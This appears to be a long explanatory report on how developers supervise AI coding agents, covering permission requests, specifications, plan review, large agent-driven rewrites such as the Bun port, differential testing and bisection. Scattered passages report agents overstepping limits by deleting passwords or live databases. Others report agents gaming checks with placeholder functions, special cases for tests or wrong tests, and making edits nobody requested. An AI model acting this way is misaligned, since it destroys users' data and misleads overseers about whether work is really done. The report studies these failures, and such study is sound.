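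Permission requests make a dangerous command hard to spot, because it appears in the same box as dozens of harmless ones. Users behave differently when a request stands out. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap must come from people rejecting plans they merely want changed, but it at least suggests that they read the plans.

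A tool could therefore ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 such commands, including ones that delete a folder and its contents, among the 355,942 actions in their logs. A developer asked to approve only these would see about one request every five sessions, instead of dozens per session. People would probably read such rare requests more carefully, but the tool would need more than a list of commands to decide when to ask, since a harmless-looking script can also delete a database.

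## How much can a person settle before the agent starts?

Before an agent starts, a person can settle what it should build, what it must leave alone and how to tell when it has finished. Stating the limits is especially important because agents rarely ask about limits nobody mentioned, and their work can look complete even when it breaks them. Reviewing the agent's plan gives people more say in what it builds, but the most direct experiment did not show that this leads to better code. Some requirements become clear only once people have something to try.

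### A specification for the booking rule

Without a specification, a reviewer has to decide whether a change is good, which is a vague question. With one, the reviewer can ask whether the change meets particular conditions. For the rule about impossible booking times, a developer could write this:

| Part | Specification | Errors a reviewer can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Change only the booking code and its tests | The agent also tidied the payment code |
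| Required behaviour | Refuse any booking that doesn't end after it starts, whether new or edited | The rule is missing from the edit page, or allows a booking from 3 pm to 3 pm |
| Required behaviour | Compare dates as well as times | The service refuses a booking from 2 pm on Monday to 10 am on Tuesday |
| Must not change | Bookings already in the database | The agent deleted or "repaired" old bookings |
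| Acceptance tests | Refuse 3 pm to 2 pm and 3 pm to 3 pm; accept 2 pm to 3 pm and the Monday-to-Tuesday booking; try all four as new bookings and as edits | The agent got either required behaviour wrong in one of these cases |

Acceptance tests are checks, chosen in advance, to decide whether the work is finished. Here they expose several possible defects that might otherwise go unnoticed. Without reading the code closely, the reviewer can check the scope from the list of changed files and the old bookings by comparing the database before and after.

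The specification still covers only what the developer thought of. It doesn't mention time zones, for example. The developer also may not have noticed that if the database already contains an impossible booking, the booking's owner can't fix a typo in the title without also correcting the times. The agent could follow every line of the specification and still annoy that user.

### When the request leaves something out

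Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested what agents do with incomplete requests. They wrote complete instructions for 48 computer tasks, then made versions in which the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints were missing or ambiguous. Twenty combinations of model and agent software attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. These are some of the results:

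| Instructions | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal usually leaves the task unfinished, which a person will notice. A missing constraint is more dangerous because the agent finishes as often as before. The 4.7% doesn't measure how often agents break unstated rules in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately supplied tools that would break them. An agent can't be expected to guess every rule, but compliance also fell by half when the instructions did mention the constraints, though ambiguously.

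Agents could ask for the missing information instead of guessing. *AM-Bench* left their questions unanswered, so it estimated the benefit of asking by assuming that any agent that asked would have done as well as with complete instructions. Under that assumption, success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing. When the constraints were missing, agents had little reason to ask about limits they didn't know existed, and success rose only from 0% to 3.2%.

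Questions can help a lot when agents do ask them. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, removed details from descriptions of real software problems and found that agents did up to 74% better when they could get information from a simulated user. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that the answer to a good question must affect the result, and the user must be able to give it. "Should the rule apply to edited bookings?" meets both conditions, but someone who only reported the bug probably couldn't say which part of the code should enforce the rule.

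### Changes nobody asked for

Agents also do things that the user never requested. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests in situations where they could easily go too far. In one, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that contained some obvious rubbish and an old-looking file. The file held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents tested deleted the passwords.

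Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without an explicit statement of what it was allowed to do, and in none of the matching runs with one. The researchers treat this as a problem for their benchmark because the statement makes the test too easy, but it is also a good reason for developers to state the agent's scope explicitly.

The agent's design also mattered. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the three more permissive products. These rates are probably much higher than in everyday use because the researchers built the scenarios to provoke overstepping.

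Agents sometimes respond to a question by making changes nobody requested. If a developer asks "why is the room search slow?", the agent may rewrite the search before the developer has decided whether the problem is worth fixing. The marking instructions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore treat a question or criticism as a request for an answer, not as permission to edit.

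Repeated requests for improvement can also produce pointless edits. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), researchers kept prompting agents after the code was already sound. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 made edits in 72% of the turns in which it said no change was needed. Such edits make the diff longer, and each could introduce a defect.

Even a careful-sounding suggestion can make a change worse. In an example from *Adversarial Review* (2026), an agent working alone added an option to an astronomy library in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. When a second AI reviewed the plan, it asked what would happen if a user called a related function separately. The agent then wrote a 32-line change that handled this case but also removed something other code relied on, and it failed the tests.

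A strict limit can also be wrong. Suppose the developer lets the agent edit two files, but the booking rule belongs in a third. If the agent obeys, it may copy the rule into both files, and the copies can later become inconsistent. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) discusses letting the agent either request an extension or extend the limit on its own and record why. A request seems better for a small task, since the developer can answer it in a few seconds and the agent still needs approval to exceed the limit.

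### How developers divide the decisions

*The Work Behind Delegation* observed 19 experienced developers working with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. It compared the drawings with Sheridan's older framework for supervising machines such as autopilots and derived seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets.

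In the older framework, a supervisor makes a plan and then translates it into commands for the machine. With a coding agent, the written plan usually serves as the command too, so any gap in the plan is also a gap in the agent's instructions. One developer said that the agent fills such gaps by guessing, and that the guesses become visible only at review.

The researchers then analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026 and found three strategies for managing this work. The first was to put more effort into planning. Developers listed things the agent should not do, named the files it could edit, and had agents ask them about missing details. One recommended defining "done" in one line: a particular test passes and nothing outside a particular file changes.

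Developers also shared supervision with other agents, which looked for stuck runs or checked finished work, but kept the decisions they thought needed their own judgement. The third strategy was to make repeated advice reusable. For example, one developer got tired of writing the same review comments and built an automatic check to replace them.

Some developers said that a good plan let an agent run for days and return clean code. The study didn't test this claim and leaves open whether more planning reduces later corrections. It also selected the threads with the most material about supervision, so the comments probably come from people who supervise agents unusually carefully.

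Reusable instructions can cause problems when nobody updates them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to fit the outdated file, and in 17 of those 20, the project's original tests then failed. Adding one sentence to the instructions prevented these rewrites.

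A developer can plan a whole job in detail and still hand it over in parts. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), two developers made plans of more than 70 steps with their agents but had the agents carry out only a few steps at a time. Half of the 99 survey respondents mentioned deciding the requirements and overall design themselves. Three developers working on unfamiliar tasks gave the agent more freedom and didn't necessarily read its code, but they watched its decisions and tested the results.

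Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of decisions at a much larger scale, using Claude to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

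The results depended on how well people knew the task. Sessions by apparent novices ended in "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for everyone rated intermediate or higher. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for experts, compared with five for novices. Expertise here means knowledge of the problem rather than of programming, so an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert on that script.

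This fits the idea that people who understand a problem can specify it better, but it isn't strong evidence. Claude judged both the person's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was asking for the right checks. A session that went well could therefore make the user look more expert. Passing tests or the user's approval could also count as verification, so some sessions counted as successes may contain defects that nobody noticed.

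### Does reviewing the plan help?

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which they study the code and propose what to do before editing anything. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) compared the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex with their own tool of the same name, which lists the agent's assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria and lets the developer comment on each one. Sixteen developers used both an ordinary plan mode and Waypoint to plan new features for a bookmark manager. Agents then implemented all 32 approved plans without further help.

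| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests about required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Developers' approved requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

Developers asked for more with Waypoint, and agents did more of what they asked. The review may not account for all of this increase, because Waypoint also instructed the agent to check its work against each criterion and record the evidence. Six of the seven requests that agents ignored under the ordinary plan mode were about planned tests, final checks or working in stages.

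The experiment couldn't show whether plan review led to more correct code. All 32 builds passed the researchers' tests, but so did 16 builds without any plan. The tests also missed serious gaps. One build passed even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes.

Waypoint also made developers more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the code. The checklist display for traces also made people more confident without helping them catch more errors. In seven of the 32 sessions, the developer approved the plan without asking for anything.

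Felder and colleagues had interviewed ten people who build software, and half of them had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One described a plan that could never have worked because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki. A reviewer who didn't know about the restriction could have read the whole plan and still approved it.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested different plans for fixing software bugs across 21,120 agent runs. A standard plan (find the fault, reproduce it, fix it, check the fix) improved the results, but agents given a poor plan did worse than agents given none. Some extra steps that looked sensible also hurt the results. The models were fairly small or old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring bad advice.

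Planning made even less difference to the final result in a study of spreadsheet tasks. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people create or analyse spreadsheets with and without a plan mode. In plan mode, the agent's questions drew out more requirements before it made any edits, and participants preferred working this way. But the finished spreadsheets were similar, and only ten people changed the first plan they saw.

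### Writing the whole specification first

Some teams go further and write a full specification before the agent produces any code. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 people who do this and studied 266 software projects. Users said that agents behaved more reliably, but that planning and review took more work. They mostly wrote specifications for new features. Specifications that included details of the code were likely to go out of date.

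There is little independent evidence that this approach produces more correct software. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes an earlier project in which an agent's specification went through 14 rounds of refinement, and the code then went through 17 rounds of checks against it. These 31 rounds led to fixes for 201 defects before a person ran the program. That count doesn't include defects the process missed, and without a comparison project, we can't tell whether the process was worth the effort.

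A specification written by an agent may also not record any of a person's decisions. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, found six projects in which agents had committed every specification. One student's entire instruction was "you can write the spec". If nobody reads the result, it contains only the agent's guesses, and code that matches them may still be wrong.

### When the requirements aren't clear yet

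In exploratory work, people may not know what they want until they see a version of it. If a company wants a better page for finding meeting rooms, its staff may be unable to say whether they prefer a map or a list until they have tried both. In the spreadsheet study, participants who worked without a plan mode gave 41% of their requirements after seeing the agent's edits. With a plan mode, the figure was still 14%.

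Writing a full specification can also take as much work as writing the code. Code has to define what happens in every case, including what to show when two rooms are equally close or when a search finds nothing. An English specification that covers every case may be as long as the program, and harder to test. For a small change, it can be quicker to look at the result and correct it.

A team can build a prototype, learn from it, and throw it away before writing a specification for the real version. Agents make this much more practical because nobody has to spend weeks on code that the team will delete. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) even argues that people should review the specification and treat all the code as disposable, since an agent can generate it again. For the room search, staff could try a map and a list with invented bookings, choose the map, and keep only that decision.

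This works less well when the important lessons come from real use. The company can't learn from a prototype with a pretend payment system that some banks take six minutes to confirm a payment. It has to let people make real payments, and deleting the prototype won't cancel their bookings or refund their money. People may also depend on the prototype by then, which makes it tempting to keep.

The prototype will also contain choices that nobody noticed. It might happen to list the nearest room first, and staff might come to rely on this without mentioning it. If the specification leaves out this order, the agent may choose a different one when it builds the real version. This is a much bigger problem when the specification for a new system is an old system that people have used for years.

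A developer can leave the goal open and still set firm limits. The request for a room-search prototype could let the agent try any design, as long as the prototype uses invented data, can't change real bookings and sends no emails. The developer can write these limits in a minute, without knowing what the finished page will look like.

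## What happens when an agent is asked to rewrite a whole system?

Coding agents can now rewrite a large system in days or weeks, and some of the results run in production even though nobody has read all the code. The most successful projects had a reference to check against, such as the old system or an existing set of tests. In the best-documented case, a port of about half a million lines, the team knew of 19 new faults eight weeks after merging it. Nearly all the published accounts come from the people who did the work, often at companies that sell coding agents, so we can't use these accounts to estimate how often such rewrites fail.

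### Five large projects

Apache SkyWalking is a nine-year-old open-source platform for monitoring software, with hundreds of production deployments. In *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project*, one of its maintainers describes using agents to replace the engines that run the platform's scripting languages. The work would normally have taken a senior engineer five to eight months, but took about five weeks. The agents could change the internals completely, as long as users' existing scripts, settings and dashboards worked exactly as before. To check this, the maintainer used tests that ran more than 1,290 expressions through the old and new engines and required identical results.

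Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and they translated 535,496 lines of Zig for about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Anthropic makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner.

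Anthropic's *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (2026) describes a second port, in which Mike Krieger, who co-leads the company's Labs group, moved an internal tool from Python to TypeScript. He ran the whole migration three times, improving the instructions between runs and throwing away the first two results.

The other two projects produced new programs. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes using 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The project cost just under $20,000. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that hundreds of agents at Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, built a web browser. Simon Willison tried the browser and described its visible faults in a post, which Conffab reproduces in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026).

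| | SkyWalking | Bun | Krieger's port | C compiler | Cursor's browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 77,000 changed | Over 1 million added | 165,000 | 100,000 | Over 1 million |
| Time | 5 weeks | 11 days | A weekend, then four nights of tests | 2 weeks | About a week |
| Separate pieces | 10 large pull requests | 1 pull request with 6,778 commits | 8 stages, each with its own check | Nearly 2,000 agent sessions, added straight to the shared code | Many small jobs, added straight to the shared code |
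| What counted as correct | Same results as the old engines; tests of the whole system | Over a million checks in Bun's existing tests | Same output as the Python version | Compiler tests; large programs such as Linux had to build | No standard described |
| What people read | Plans and parts of the code | Translation rules, agents' output and some of the code | Not described | Mainly signs of agents' mistakes, to improve the tests | Not described |
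| Faults reported | Shortcuts and wrong tests, caught during the work | 19 regressions, all since fixed | Small annoyances, found by the overnight tests | Slow output; new features often broke old ones | Garbled tab title, badly styled buttons |

A regression is something that used to work and no longer does.

Nobody could have read the whole Bun port in 11 days. At 500 lines an hour, the fastest speed SmartBear recommends, a million lines would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. SkyWalking's pull requests were smaller, but they averaged 7,700 lines, 19 times the maximum size SmartBear recommends.

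Sumner concentrated on the rules for writing the code. Before the agents wrote anything, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common Zig patterns. The resulting guide has about 600 lines, according to Gergely Orosz's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Sumner read through both the guide and a second document on handling memory. During the run, Sumner read the agents' output, checked that AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and compared much of the new code with the old side by side. When agents repeated a mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

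The SkyWalking maintainer had to intervene more directly. When Claude met an obstacle that conflicted with the plan, it tended to improvise a workaround and keep going. The maintainer regularly stopped it, revised the plan and started again.

### Comparing the old system with the new one

Differential testing means running two systems on the same inputs and looking for differences. For a rewrite, it works like this:

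1. Collect inputs, ideally from real use.
2. Give both systems identical copies of the starting data.
3. Send each input to both systems, and record their replies and anything else that matters, such as database changes and emails.
4. Filter out differences that never matter, such as the time at which each system replied.
5. Group the remaining differences by cause, and have a person decide whether the new system is wrong, the old one was wrong, or either behaviour is acceptable.
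6. Correct the new system and run everything again.

The team should also break the new system on purpose to check that the comparison detects the fault. Anthropic's guide recommends this for any test that will decide whether a migration has succeeded.

Suppose a team has asked an agent to rewrite the booking service and replays 300,000 requests from the past year. The two versions differ on 3,000 of them, but these all come from four causes:

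| Request | Old service | New service | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book 3 pm to 4 pm, right after another meeting | Accepts | Refuses | Correct the new service |
| Book 3 pm to 2 pm | Accepts | Refuses | Keep the new behaviour |
| Search for a free room | Lists the nearest first | Lists rooms alphabetically | Ask users, and probably restore the old order |
| Cancel a meeting | Emails everyone invited | Sends nothing | Correct the new service |

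The developer has four decisions to make instead of tens of thousands of lines to read. The first difference is the silent defect from earlier, which a few random bookings would usually miss, but a year of real bookings will include many back-to-back meetings that reveal it. Users have already supplied the inputs and the old service supplies the answers, so nobody has to think of the right test, which was the main difficulty in *Looks Fine to Me*.

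The old system is also a more reliable check than tests the agent writes itself. In the SkyWalking project, Claude sometimes misunderstood what the code should do and wrote tests that expected the wrong result. The tests passed, and a second AI system, Codex, had to catch the mistakes. When the expected result comes from the old system, the agent's misunderstanding can't affect it.

Agents can satisfy other checks without doing the work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude put empty placeholders in place of functions that had errors. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that Bun's tests were running, because skipped tests don't report failures.

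Bun's team mainly ran the old system's tests on the new one, which was possible because those tests were in TypeScript and didn't depend on Zig or Rust. This is similar to comparing the two systems' outputs directly, but it covers only the behaviour that somebody had written a test for.

If the old and new systems differ on a share *p* of requests, the chance of finding no differences in *n* randomly chosen requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. So if 300,000 randomly chosen requests showed no differences, the systems would very probably differ on fewer than one in 100,000 similar requests.

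Krieger's comparison used seven realistic scenarios. By the same reasoning, seven clean results can't rule out differences in about a third of what users do. The comparison is stronger evidence than this suggests, because Krieger didn't choose the scenarios at random and also compared the output of every command. But the small number of scenarios helps explain why a longer set of tests, which Claude designed and ran on four successive nights, still found things to fix.

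Agents can also use a reference to locate a fault. Carlini's agents got stuck compiling Linux because it is one huge task and they all ran into the same bug. Carlini then used GCC, an established C compiler, for most of the files and the new compiler for the rest. If Linux worked, the fault wasn't in the files compiled with the new compiler. If it broke, the agents could move some of those files back to GCC and try again. By halving the suspects each time, they could find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten rounds. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the new compiler, and these took more work to find.

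A team can also compare memory use and speed. Prisma, which uses Bun to host its customers' software, ran the same script on the old and new versions of Bun. The old version passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds, while the new one peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. Sumner had started the rewrite to get rid of memory problems, so this reduction was intended.

### What the checks miss

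A rewritten system is known to match the original only for the inputs someone tried and the effects someone recorded. The Bun port shows what can go wrong with untested inputs and unrecorded effects.

One regression came from a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. It checks a value and, in doing so, adds a file to a list that Bun needs for reloading web pages during development. Zig always runs the line, but Rust leaves this kind of check out of the finished version. The finished version of the new Bun therefore stopped adding the file, while the version developers use for debugging still worked. A person comparing the two lines side by side could easily have missed the difference, so reading the code wouldn't necessarily have been a better way to catch the bug.

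Another regression came from a temporary number that an agent had left in the code. It cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded. The lower limit also exposed a mistake that agents had copied from the old code, and Bun crashed.

An old mistake can stay hidden if the new system behaves the same way as the old one. Krieger treated every change in behaviour as a bug. That is a sensible rule for a port, but it would require an agent rewriting the booking service to keep accepting meetings that end before they start, such as one from 3 pm to 2 pm.

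Ordinary requests are also a poor test of security, because attackers send unusual ones. Suppose both booking services let someone read another company's bookings by changing a number in the web address. Comparing their replies to recorded requests won't reveal the problem, because the replies will match even if one of those requests exploits it. After merging the port, Bun's team went through 11 rounds of AI security review. It also added continuous fuzzing (testing with automatically generated inputs) for all of Bun's parsers, which read code and data files. This led to about 15 more pull requests.

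Comparing what programs print doesn't show how fast they run, so speed has to be measured separately. Carlini's compiler passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, but the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off.

Maintainability is the hardest quality to test. In the SkyWalking project, Claude sometimes passed a test by adding a special case for it, which left code that others couldn't extend, so the maintainer had to review how the code worked as well as its results. Carlini describes the compiler's code as reasonable but far below an expert's. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, the creator of the Swift programming language, reviewed the compiler and was generally impressed.

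Sumner had Bun translated almost line by line so that people who knew the old code would recognise the new, but the result doesn't yet look like normal Rust. About 4% of the code is in "unsafe" blocks, where Rust can't guarantee that memory is handled correctly. In the forum discussion *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, one developer argues that a traditional rewrite would have produced proper Rust by this point, so the $165,000 paid for more technical debt (work that somebody will have to do later).

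In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks why anyone should trust Bun's tests to check a million unreviewed lines when the same tests had missed so many bugs in the old code. Kelley isn't neutral, since Bun was abandoning Zig and relations between the two projects had broken down. "Unreviewed" also overstates it, because Sumner read some of the code and AI reviewers examined all of it.

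The main objection is still fair. Bun 1.4.0 fixes 128 bugs that the existing tests hadn't kept out of the last Zig version. Passing the same tests is evidence that the new code is about as good as the old in the ways they cover. Rust's compiler adds some assurance, but mostly against memory errors.

The count of 19 regressions is also provisional because it dates from July, when the new Bun was available only as a preview. *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) lists 202 issues fixed in the first update after the stable release. We can't tell from this number how many came from the rewrite, because Bun fixes a lot of issues anyway. The announcement of version 1.4 counts more than 2,900 fixed since version 1.3.0.

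### Systems with nothing to compare against

A new program can still be checked against a reference. Carlini's agents wrote every line of the compiler, but they had existing test suites, real programs to compile, and GCC. Browser builders can use public web standards tests, which Willison had called the "cheat code" for such a project. Lin's account of the Cursor browser gives the number of lines of code and shows a screenshot, but doesn't mention a standard the browser had to meet. The line count and screenshot show that the browser works to some extent, but not how well.

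Lin was more cautious about the company's own product. Agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's code from one user-interface toolkit to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

In Wu, Shihipar and Willison's conversation *Claude Fable, Claude Tag, and Anthropic's Culture* (2026), the Anthropic side argues that rewrites have become a good idea for teams with good tests. One reason is that the existing code is a specification, and may be the only complete one. A team rewriting a booking service, for example, doesn't have to write down hundreds of rules before the agent starts, because the old code already implements them.

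The same team would have no such help if it asked for a new feature that suggests the best time for a meeting. It could test that each suggested room is free and large enough, and that everyone is available. But a feature that always suggested 8 am on Monday could pass all these tests. People would have to judge whether the suggestions were good, and their opinions might change after using the feature for a few weeks.

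### Replacing a system in pieces or all at once

In an incremental replacement, the new system takes over one part of the work at a time while the old one handles the rest. The booking team could start with room search, which doesn't change any data, then move bookings for one office, and then for the others. Each step is easier to check, and real use can expose a misunderstanding before the agent has built much on it.

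The disadvantage is that both systems have to work together in the meantime. If some people book a room through the old service and others through the new one, each service needs access to the other's bookings, or they will sell the same room twice. Somebody has to write the code that keeps the two services consistent, test it, and eventually delete it. Sumner, who had ported part of an earlier program by hand, chose to translate Bun all at once to avoid this temporary code.

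Agents sometimes try to rewrite everything at once without asking. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes an agent that had to move a user interface to new technology and tried to convert every component at once. The developer wanted it to convert one component first and connect that component to the rest of the system, which would have given people something working to try. An agent that converts everything at once can do a lot of work before anyone discovers that the technology is unsuitable or that the agent misunderstood a requirement.

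The agents in that essay are old, but those on the Bun port worked in much the same way, finishing a first translation of the whole codebase before any of it worked. At one point they faced about 16,000 compiler errors. Sumner had reduced the risk by trying the rules on three files before applying them to all 1,448. According to Anthropic's guide, the trial exposed two serious problems that the agents would otherwise have repeated throughout the code.

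Rewriting a whole system at once is also less risky when a failed attempt takes a few days instead of a year, which is why Krieger could throw away two complete versions. But starting again doesn't help a team that has misunderstood what users want, since the third version will be wrong in the same way as the first. Giving users a working piece is still the best way to find out what they want.

A team can also build a system all at once and introduce it gradually. Sumner merged the Bun port on 14 May 2026. Claude Code began using it on 17 June, and other users could try it as a preview. Jiacai Liu (2026), an outside engineer, objects that a preview doesn't replace human review, and that the risk now falls on everyone who runs Bun in production. A preview reveals faults that tests miss, but only those its users encounter and report.

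Anthropic moved more gradually from Git, the standard tool for storing versions of code, to its own system, Scion (Anthropic, 2026). *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reports that seven people built Scion and that the move took five months. A chart there shows that a new system for reviewing changes, Antique, ran alongside ordinary pull requests from late May and had almost replaced them by mid-July. Merged changes grew from about 2,500 a day in May to a peak of about 30,000 a day in September, so the load on the old tools was growing during the switch.

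Newman (2026), in *Anthropic's Scion*, calls Scion a four-year project finished in five months and a well-documented example of serious engineering. Anthropic also had earlier systems to learn from. In *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*, typesanitizer, who works on version control at the software company Databricks, points to posts arguing that Scion borrows heavily from Mononoke, which Meta built. An existing design leaves fewer decisions to make, but a team can't run a design to check the new system's output against it. A team replacing Git does have one very good check, which is to retrieve the same version of the code from both systems and confirm that every file is identical.

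People still had to make some decisions about Scion. InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) notes that Scion's design gives up the ability to work offline in exchange for storing less data on each machine. Comparing Scion with Git could show that this ability was lost, but not whether the trade was worthwhile. Anthropic's engineers also had to stop Claude from overcomplicating parts of the system after AI reviewers raised hypothetical problems.

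### Do these projects refute the advice to keep tasks small?

Published rewrites are a sample biased toward successes. Suppose 100 teams try a rewrite and 20 succeed. If 15 of the successful teams write about it and only two of the others do, readers will see 15 successes in 17 attempts, or 88%, when the real rate is 20%. These numbers are invented, but failed attempts are easy to hide. Anthropic's guide says that the worst outcome is now to delete the work and try again, and outsiders can't count attempts that were deleted. Carlini does report that an earlier model, Opus 4.5, produced a compiler that couldn't handle any large real project, but only as background to a later success.

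The successful projects also had unusual advantages. Orosz lists three conditions for repeating the Bun port: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well the port will work. Many old systems have poor tests and have lost the people who understood them.

Even so, a few successes are enough to refute the strictest version of the advice, that people should never accept more code than they can read. Bun and Claude Code have many users, and the new version was working for them before anyone could have read it all. Strong checks replaced much of the reading that would otherwise have been necessary.

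The projects are weaker evidence against small tasks themselves, because the agents' tasks were mostly small. In the Bun port, a typical job was to translate one file or fix one failing test, and AI reviewers checked the result before the agents moved on. Only the change Sumner accepted at the end was large. No team seems to have done the same rewrite twice, once in large pieces and once in small ones that people read, so we don't know how many of the 19 regressions a more traditional approach would have avoided.

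The booking service's team should build the comparison before asking for the rewrite. With a year of recorded requests and a clear idea of which differences matter, it can reasonably give the agent the whole job. If the team can't say what it would replay or what the service is supposed to do, it should start with the room search.

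## How easily can an agent's mistake be found and undone?

A mistake in code is usually easier to undo when it arrives in a small change, because fewer lines could contain it and less later work depends on it. But if an agent deletes data or sends a payment, the effects may be permanent even if the task is small. In three well-documented incidents, an agent deleted a live database during ordinary work. The main causes were the agent's access and gaps in what people could see, and task size mattered little. People recovered the data only because another copy existed.

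To recover from a mistake, a team must notice it, find its cause, reverse it, and repair the damage it has already done. In the earlier payment example, restoring the 30-minute limit is quick, but the double bookings remain. If the service double-books four rooms a day, a team that notices on the first day has four disputes to settle, and one that notices after three weeks has 84.

### Finding the faulty change

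Suppose the booking service worked a month ago and now refuses back-to-back meetings. Since then, agents have made 64 changes of 100 lines each. A developer can find the faulty one by bisection, which means repeatedly testing the middle of the history:

1. Write a test that books 3 pm to 4 pm right after an existing meeting.
2. Run it on the version after change 32. If it fails, the fault came in with one of the first 32 changes. If it passes, the fault came in later.
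3. Test the middle of the remaining half, and continue until one change is left.

Bisection halves the number of suspect changes with each test, so six tests are enough to find the faulty one among 64. For *n* changes, it takes about log₂ *n* tests. If each change has 100 lines, the developer then has 20 minutes of reading at 300 lines an hour. If the same 6,400 lines had arrived as a single change, bisection couldn't narrow them down, and reading them would take over 21 hours. An agent may find the fault much sooner, especially if an error message points to the right line. Bisection helps most when the symptom appears far from its cause.

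Bisection requires a test that reproduces the fault, so it can't reveal a defect that nobody has noticed. The test also has to be reliable. If a fault appears in one run out of five, it takes 21 passes in a row to bring the chance of overlooking it below 1%.

Bisection also requires the system to run at each step. If ten versions in a row won't start and the fault appeared among them, bisection can only narrow the search to 11 changes totaling 1,100 lines. Cutting a large change into 64 pieces therefore helps only if the service works after each piece. In the Bun port, the agents translated the whole program before any of it ran, so nobody could have tested the early versions. If every version had run, bisection could have searched the port's 6,778 commits in about 13 tests.

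Teams sometimes discard the intermediate versions of an agent's work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) notes that work by Codex and Cursor tends to enter projects through squash merging, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one. This keeps the project's history tidy, but it records even a large pull request as a single step.

### Undoing a change after other work builds on it

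A change is usually easy to revert soon after it is made, but reverting gets harder once other developers and agents have edited the same files. Suppose each file in a project has an independent 10% chance of having been edited since the faulty change. The chance that all of the change's files are untouched is 81% if it covered two files (0.9²) but only 1.5% if it covered 40 (0.9⁴⁰). Later edits to the same file don't always conflict with the revert, but a large change has many more places where they could.

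A revert can also apply without merge conflicts and still break the service. If a large change introduced a new way to store bookings, and a later feature for recurring meetings uses it, reverting the change breaks that feature. The team then has to remove both or keep the change and fix the fault. It will often prefer a fix anyway, because reverting 6,400 lines to remove one wrong symbol discards a lot of good work.

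Merge conflicts give some indirect evidence about these collisions. A conflict occurs when two people or agents have changed the same part of the code and Git can't combine their versions automatically. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AGENTICFLICT*, replayed the merging of 107,026 agent pull requests and found conflicts in 27.7% of them. They sorted the pull requests into ten groups by the number of lines added and deleted:

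| Median lines changed in the group | Share with a conflict |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.9% |
| 25 | Nearly 30% |
| 46 to 185 | 32% to 33% |
| Larger | Slightly lower |

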